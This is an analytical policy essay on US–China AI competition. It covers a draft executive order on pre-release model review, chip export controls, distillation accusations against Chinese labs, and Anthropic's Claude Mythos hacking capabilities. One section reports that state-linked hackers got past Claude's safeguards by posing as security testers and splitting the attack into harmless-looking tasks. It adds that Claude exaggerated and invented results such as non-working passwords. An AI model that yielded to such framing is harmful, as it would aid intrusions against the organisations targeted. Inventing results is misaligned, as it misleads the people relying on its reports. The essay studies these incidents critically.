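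The 90 days were a real drawback. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted Trump to sign the draft, accept that a company taking part would release its models later than one that didn't. In June Sacks told Fox Business that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that "every month counts" (*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he was right, 90 days was between a third and a half of that lead. But the draft would have delayed the release of a finished model, and its developer could have kept using that model and training the next one. A Chinese company would also find it harder to copy a model that nobody could buy yet. The developer would have lost some sales, and perhaps some customers. That matters a lot to officials who measure the race by market share, but much less to anyone worried about who has the most capable system.

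Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cut the period from 90 days to 30 and kept the sentence ruling out compulsory licences. The China argument had in effect shortened a voluntary procedure. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbyist who used to work for Vice President JD Vance judged that Sacks had won a battle but "lost the war". Sacks disagreed. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

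The voluntary system was not ready when the government next wanted to restrict a model. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit a new model to about twenty approved partners. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes executives asking for formal rules because they found the improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May, when they warned that a White House without an agreed procedure would overreach under pressure. The two-week postponement probably made little difference, since agencies had 60 days to design the new system and were unlikely to have finished by 12 June even without it. Saif Khan, who had worked on technology policy under Biden, blamed officials for dismissing the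 risks over a longer period and so neither hiring experts nor preparing. In September Trump was still publicly treating AI as a contest with China and rejecting calls to slow down, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race with China to superintelligence is largely an American narrative. He doubts that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate everyone else, though he doesn't deny that Chinese companies compete with American ones. He fears that Americans could start such a race by acting as if it had already begun. Transformer's article, written by one of his co-authors, sets out much of the evidence.

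China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that is a fairly weak commitment compared with a national crash programme. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Several leading Chinese scientists think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so they doubt that ever larger language models will lead to it. The government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

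Spending supports the same conclusion. Zhipu, one of the better-known Chinese developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers focus on efficiency, widespread use and putting AI into machines.

Published plans are weak evidence about secret projects. The Manhattan Project, for example, didn't appear in public plans. Computing power is better evidence because large data centres are hard to hide. Comparing Zhipu with OpenAI is a little unfair, since Zhipu is a fairly small company and OpenAI is one of the richest. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years, and its chief executive later said the goal was artificial superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to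 build AGI.

Chinese models are good too. According to Abiri, the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Sacks opposes regulation, but his estimate of six to nine months isn't outlandish. In late 2026 Chinese companies were still some months behind the American leaders, but the best models that anyone can download and run were Chinese.

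A shortage of chips may also partly explain why China appears uninterested in a sprint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the reason, their strategy could change once they have more of both.

Chinese companies are competing closely, and some of them want to build AGI, but there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. Arguments against regulation often move from the claim that companies are competing to the claim that the government is racing. If the worry is that Chinese companies will win customers, AI is like many other industries, and Americans regulate medicines and cars even though foreign companies make those too. The claim that any delay could be fatal makes sense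 only if the race is for a decisive advantage. Yet several of the officials who talk most about the race don't seem to believe it is that kind of race. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Arbel and Tokson object that this kind of competition has no finish line, so it can't justify suspending normal policy until somebody wins.

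There is some evidence that talk of a race with China itself does harm. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House released its AI plan, a Chinese participant told an American researcher that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

### What a rule costs

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. On this view, every month gained adds more to national security than any amount of oversight could. The belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules slow developers down considerably, and that a country that gets ahead without safeguards is more secure.

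Abiri thinks all three are false. AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Racing without safeguards would also make disinformation and biological weapons easier to produce, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems they couldn't control.

The objection that leads are short is less decisive than it looks. Losing three months of a six-month lead is a large loss for anyone who expects those six months to matter. Pollution controls are also an imperfect guide to rules on a technology that changes every few months. The third point is the strongest, because a lead is of little use if the system that provides it is unsafe.

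Whether a sprint is worthwhile depends on how the danger of an accident compares with the danger of losing to a rival. The same comparison applies to a single rule. Someone who believes in the Regulation Sacrifice has decided in advance that no rule can reduce the danger of an accident by more than it increases the danger of losing.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of a race also changes how much danger people will accept. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. He thought engineers should estimate a risk and let the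 public and its representatives decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West note that he developed these ideas during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They argue that AI companies now cite a race with China to justify setting their own limits, which could lead to unreliable military systems that an enemy can exploit.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has come close to stating the view that Khlaaf and West criticise. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. But Khlaaf and West make the Cold War sound more careful than it was, since the hydrogen bomb went ahead with very little public debate. They blame AI safety organisations as well as the companies, although many people in those organisations supported SB 1047, which would have let a public authority enforce safety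 requirements.

The case for speed is stronger when it concerns a particular rule. A company that finds a flaw in hospital software needs to release the repair quickly, and a long review could leave hospitals exposed while a foreign laboratory catches up. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that choosing which companies see a model first also gives officials a way to favour some over others. They still thought the draft order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It would have given selected defenders early access to a dangerous model, so that they could repair their systems before everyone else could use the model.

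## Reports of Chinese misuse and copying, and the case for restricting rivals

Arguments about a race with China are mostly about what Chinese companies might do next, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported an actual incident, in which hackers used its model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Three months later it accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. Both reports were useful to people who wanted to restrict Chinese companies, but Anthropic used only the second to argue for limits on chip sales.

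### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, which the company discovered in mid-September, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

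People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the hackers claimed to be testing clients' defences for security firms, and they divided the job into tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

That percentage does not measure how much more damage the group did with AI than it could have done without it. A machine that makes several requests a second will do most of the work by almost any count. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic disclosed this, although it made the attack sound less formidable.

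Outsiders could confirm very little of Anthropic's report because it named no victims and included none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that would have let other organisations look for the same intruders. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published such traces when it described suspected Chinese hackers using AI. Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims' names, but that doesn't explain why it left out the traces. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected complaints from security specialists, one of whom called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Readers had to trust Anthropic about the link to the Chinese state, which mattered most politically.

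The general claim has held up better than the critics expected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the same approach had spread to criminals and lone individuals, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. This time Anthropic published technical traces for some of its cases. This evidence still comes from Anthropic, but OpenAI and Volexity had also found suspected Chinese hackers using AI.

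In 2025 Anthropic asked for better safeguards on AI models, more sharing of information about attacks, and more use of AI by defenders, but didn't mention chips. It also asked why anyone should keep developing models that hackers could misuse in this way, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. That may be true, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to go through the evidence, but the answer also suits Anthropic's commercial interests because it sells Claude.

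Limits on chip sales to China would not have stopped this campaign, because the hackers used an American model on an American company's service. Closer monitoring and identity checks might have stopped it. Chip limits could still help indirectly, because hackers who lose access to Claude will turn to Chinese models, and a shortage of chips could keep those models weaker. A security researcher called The Grugq asked why China's hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in the AI race. If Chinese models were worse for this purpose in 2025, keeping them worse had some value. But the spread of the method by 2026 suggests that this would have delayed similar attacks for only a limited time.

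### LeCun's charge

Democratic Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that open models, which anyone can download and run, would be regulated out of existence. David Sacks had made a similar accusation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

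Anthropic had already answered Sacks in October. Jack Clark, one of its founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then published a long statement affirming his support for American leadership in AI and for start-ups. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, is a better answer to the charge about start-ups, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

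That doesn't answer LeCun's point about open models. Their developers can't ban a hacker's account or watch what people do with a downloaded copy, so a rule requiring such monitoring would be much harder on Meta than on Anthropic. But the espionage report contained no proposal for such a rule, and the attackers had used a closed model, so the incident is weak evidence against open ones. LeCun also had an interest, because he worked for Meta, which had open models to protect. His suspicion gained some support the following February, when Anthropic, by then writing about Chinese laboratories, argued that the danger from copied models "multiplies" if their makers release them openly.

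### Copying through distillation

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to give similar answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Answers are most useful for training when they include the reasoning the model writes out before it replies, so American companies try to hide much of that reasoning.

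In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI complained of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (quoted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used middlemen who resell access.

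By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives the counts from its February and September reports.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
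| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The periods are too different for a fair ranking, although Alibaba would probably still come first. Anthropic gave more grounds for these accusations than it had for the one about espionage. It wrote that it had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, that details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. These claims are specific and would be risky to invent, but Anthropic hasn't published the records that would prove them.

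OpenAI's public accusation involved less activity than Anthropic's and came with less evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Alibaba's campaign, by Anthropic's count, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity it found to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons.

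### The government's version and the replies

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, five of which Anthropic also accused. The agencies may have evidence of their own, but Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the two accounts may not be independent. Accounts that repeat the same information can seem to confirm each other, as Joseph Alsop's and Thomas Phillips's missile figures did in 1958.

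The advisory also makes stronger claims than Anthropic did. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' progress depended "in significant part" on copying, whereas the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a count of exchanges doesn't show how good the models would have been without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the published figures. Anthropic's own experiments provide better evidence, because distillation produced large gains in them from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected. Copying on this scale could therefore matter a great deal, but it is still unclear how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model.

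Some of the dates in the advisory seem inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but most of the twelve came out after R1's release in January 2025. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, too late to have been copied by mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, or combined several copying campaigns into one. Either way, the list does not support the popular idea that DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough was mostly a copy.

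China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that when American officials accused Moonshot in July of stealing intellectual property for the model, researchers outside China also complained that there was no evidence.

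Tian's first point is true but doesn't answer the accusation, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. The charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used without permission, and OpenAI had asked the government in 2025 to let it train on copyrighted work without paying. Chinese laboratories can reasonably ask why American companies may learn from other people's work when nobody may learn from theirs. But a hypocritical complaint can still be accurate and concern something dangerous.

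### What officials did with the reports

The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify about the espionage campaign in December 2025. The distillation reports contributed to a wider official effort that led to the September advisory. The advisory recommends that American companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information. These measures fit the evidence fairly well, and none requires restricting chips or slowing American research.

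Some officials warned about Chinese spying without relying on the companies. In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. Their letter, which Banks's office published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), cites the conviction of a former Google employee for stealing AI secrets and a 2025 report on security at American laboratories. It does not mention the hacking campaign or distillation. The senators were mainly worried that China would steal the trained models themselves, and they asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed.

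In September, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its AI models.

### Where chip controls came from

The most important American restriction on Chinese AI predates these reports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and said it would usually refuse. The rule defined the chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with one another. It applied even to chips made abroad with American tools or software, including those from the plants in Taiwan that produce most of these chips. It also restricted chipmaking machines and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories.

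Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip for China that exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on it. A second rule in October 2023 restricted the H800 too, so Nvidia designed the less powerful H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip as well, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory.

Officials justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance of its own citizens. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said shortly before the first rule that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This was national securitization, in which officials treated China as the threat and American power as the thing to protect.

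Some of the people behind the policy also worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early work of CSET, which studied China's dependence on foreign chips. Several CSET staff joined the Biden administration, including its first director, Jason Matheny, who had worked at an Oxford institute that studied threats to human survival. People with these concerns saw chips as a good thing to control because advanced AI needs large numbers of them, only a few companies can make them, and, unlike software, they can't be copied. A government that can track chips has some chance of enforcing a safety agreement later.

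The experts on catastrophic risk did not invent the controls. The United States had already restricted the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and persuaded the Dutch government not to let China buy the best chipmaking machines. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Military planners would probably have wanted a similar policy anyway. The experts supplied research and staff, and they may have influenced the focus on AI. But officials defended the resulting policy in terms of American primacy, which could make a later safety agreement with China harder to reach.

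### Whether copying strengthens the case for chip controls

Anthropic claimed in February that distillation attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls". One of its two arguments was that copying on a large scale takes advanced chips. But the American company's computers produce the answers, and the copier needs chips mainly to train on them, which usually takes far fewer than training a model from scratch. If copying lets rivals catch up with fewer chips, chip controls do less than their supporters hoped.

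Anthropic accepts part of this, since it also writes that distillation undermines the controls. But it argues that people have misread China's rapid progress as proof that the controls don't work, when the progress came partly from copying. On this view, if American companies stop the copying, Chinese laboratories will have to rely on their own chips, and their shortage of chips will matter more. The argument is coherent, but it answers an objection to the controls without providing evidence that they work.

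Anthropic's explanation that copying is the main reason for Chinese progress could become impossible to refute. If Chinese models fall behind, supporters can credit the controls, and if the models catch up, supporters can blame copying. Strategic Air Command's analysts protected their theory about hidden missiles similarly. But Anthropic's explanation can be tested. In October 2026 the company reported that new safeguards had left copiers with 90 to 99 per cent less data, according to EconoTimes. If other American companies achieve similar reductions and Chinese laboratories still keep up over the next year or two, copying was not the main reason for their progress.

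Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation. Martindale thinks it will be particularly hard to prevent laboratories from buying other people's saved conversations with American models.

Copying can be treated as a safety problem because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that a copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even from exchanges that contain little about either. In late September the company warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. This is a reason for concern, though it would apply equally to a careless American developer.

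Anthropic says that before GLM-5.3 came out, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards got in the way. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the protections on those to be weaker. If this account is right, the weakest safeguards at any leading American company helped to determine what Zhipu could copy. That is a good argument for requiring all of these companies to meet a common standard, but most people who cite the race with China want nearly the opposite from Congress.

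### Effects on Chinese AI

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied whether American policy affected how Chinese developers work. They counted how often people made their own copies of software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy events between 2022 and 2024. For projects related to language models, the weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also published relatively more on making AI run with less computing power.

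The paper suggests that the controls made open models more valuable to China, because developers can run and adapt them without depending on a foreign supplier. If so, the policy had the side effect of favoring models that are harder to guard against catastrophic misuse. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and even that is less certain than it appears from the numbers. They could not see where developers lived, so they guessed from the time of day, counting activity in the first eighteen hours as Chinese and in the remaining six as American. If the timestamps are in Universal Time, as GitHub's normally are, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the American morning. An even rise around the clock would then look three times as large in China as in America.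 The measured difference is about twelvefold, so this can't explain all of it. Also, one of the four events was a law meant mainly to subsidise American chip factories. Another came less than four weeks before DeepSeek released V3, and that release would have drawn attention to Chinese models whatever Washington had done.

Chinese policy had favoured open-source software since at least 2015, as the paper acknowledges, and companies have commercial reasons to give models away when trying to win users from better-known rivals. The controls probably strengthened a tendency that already existed. They also seem to have held Chinese laboratories back, as intended. DeepSeek worked hard to get more out of weaker chips, which it would have had less reason to do if it could have bought better ones.

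### Who gains

Anthropic and OpenAI would gain commercially from restrictions on Chinese laboratories. Johnson describes Moonshot's Kimi as one of several Chinese open models that perform well enough for many users at little or no cost. American companies may lose customers to these models. Anthropic sells nothing in China, so it loses no customers there to chip controls, which may also leave more chips for American buyers. But a company that cared only about security would probably ask for the same controls, and Anthropic's other measures are consistent with either a commercial or a security motive. Its safeguards against copying protect both its business and the public, though they occasionally block legitimate requests. In June 2026 the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, despite the company's support for the policy.

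Nvidia uses the same rivalry to argue for selling chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls on chips a failure in May 2025. He argues that they hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and that the United States will lead only if the world's developers, including China's, build on American technology. Nvidia has billions of dollars in sales at stake, but Huang's argument has some support. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that found American restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. But China had strong reasons to build its own chip industry even without the controls, and while it does so, Nvidia would be supplying Chinese laboratories with advanced chips, which they lack more than anything else.

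Anthropic and Nvidia disagree partly about whether winning means having the most capable systems or the largest market share. The Trump administration has tried to satisfy both. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it offered similar terms for the much better H200, this time for 25 per cent. The payments make sense if the main issue is who profits from the Chinese market, but they do nothing to reduce the military danger that officials cited to justify the controls.

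## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: a warning used to sell, then to shut down

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August two researchers announced that they had built their own copy of the full model. OpenAI published the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people in the field remembered the episode as a false alarm. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were both at OpenAI at the time, later helped found Anthropic, which withheld a model in April 2026 on much stronger evidence of danger.

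### The April warning

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and feared that some would take little care over who used them. It wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

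*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model. The model found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs on that system cost less than $20,000 in total. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Some of the company's engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

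Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without help. Every leading developer was pursuing the same improvements, so the forecast about other companies was easy to believe.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone else could exploit them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source software groups.

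Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, says the company withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this. Anthropic could have sold the model without breaking its own rules, which is some evidence that its concern was sincere. But the policy also set no test that the model had to pass before Anthropic could reverse the decision.

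The announcement also made a version of the race argument. Anthropic wrote that these abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and that governments should help them keep it. The company could have presented flaws in every major operating system as a danger to everyone, since they endanger a hospital in China about as much as one in Ohio. It did mention the public around the world, but when discussing what governments should do, it wrote mainly about democracies and their adversaries.

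### Whether the fear was marketing

David Sacks had given critics an explanation six months earlier, when he charged that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" and was mainly to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). This charge fits the Mythos case rather badly, because Anthropic did not ask for licences or a new law in the announcement. It is easier to argue that Anthropic was advertising. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compares the company to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in a wolf business and offering to manage the wolf problem, but adds that people who tell the fable tend to forget that the wolf does come in the end.

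Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected more specifically that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated tools or given its false-positive rate, meaning how often it reported a flaw that wasn't there. She thought that withholding the model supported Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to check the company's claims. Henry Ajder disagreed and thought the claims looked substantial. Both commented in a press article that the AI Now Institute excerpted.

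The missing number mattered because a tool's usefulness depends on how many of its reported flaws are real. If it reports 10,000 flaws and only 500 are real, defenders and attackers alike need skilled people to examine about twenty reports for each real flaw. If 9,000 are real, almost anyone can use the results. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites research on similar models that caught nearly every real flaw but also invented plausible ones in sound code. Anthropic had published only how often its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings, which was in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they reviewed. Tom's Hardware complained that the claim of thousands of severe flaws depended on those 198 reviews, and called the announcement "part-marketing, part-truth".

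Khlaaf was right about the missing figures, but Anthropic had given the model to some outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73 per cent of the expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average against 16 for Opus 4.6. False alarms can't have inflated the number of captures, because each attempt either succeeds or fails.

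The simulation was easier than a real attack because the testers gave the model access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. By May a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in three of ten.

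With its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update on 22 May, Anthropic answered much of Khlaaf's question about false positives. The model had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. About 91 per cent of those checked were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated, so more than a quarter were real flaws that were less serious than it thought. The April figure of 89 per cent measured something slightly different, but that small sample seems to have made the model look more accurate than it was.

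These numbers are enough to rule out the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. They don't give the false-positive rate for all of the model's findings, because the firms checked only those it had rated as serious. The report also didn't compare the model with older, non-AI tools.

Results varied between projects too. Live in the Future recounts that Mythos reported five flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, and that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, confirmed one, which was minor. He called the excitement "primarily marketing" and noted that other AI tools had already led to hundreds of repairs in cURL. Those repairs may explain why Mythos found so little there, and five reports are a small sample. By contrast, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version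 with Opus 4.6.

The damage a model like this would do in the wrong hands is harder to estimate. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis, points out that people were already using AI to look for software flaws, and that the bigger problem is what happens after they find them. It quotes a former FBI official's remark that America's adversaries "have gotten really good without AI". Anthropic's own figures support the second point. By 22 May the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

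Attackers with a similar model could exploit the flaws in that backlog before defenders repaired them. Anthropic predicted in early June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. The Chinese company Zhipu had one by late September, according to its own assessment.

### Why a true warning can be profitable

A claim that a model finds security flaws better than almost any human expert is frightening, but it also makes the model attractive as a security product. A bank's head of security who believes the warning has a strong reason to want the model, and a stronger one if independent testers confirm the claim. Critics who asked whether Anthropic's statements were a warning or an advertisement often assumed they couldn't be both.

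The Glasswing partners were among the most valuable customers an AI company could have. Once they had used their free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Insurance Journal reported that parts of the American government also clamoured for access. Anthropic raised $65 billion that spring at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors had many other reasons to invest, so nobody can say how much the publicity about Mythos contributed.

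Withholding the model from everyone else presumably cost Anthropic sales. The loss may have been smaller than it appears, because the company was short of computing power and might not have been able to serve the extra customers anyway. When it released a model of this kind in June, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had enough capacity to offer more.

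None of this shows that Anthropic warned people in order to make money. It disclosed that more than a third of the flaws checked were less serious than the model had claimed or were not real, and that most of the reported flaws remained unrepaired. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left that out. Commercial pressure more plausibly affected how long Anthropic withheld the model, because a warning attracts customers but a company earns little from most of them until it decides the product is safe to sell to them.

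### The release of Fable 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards.

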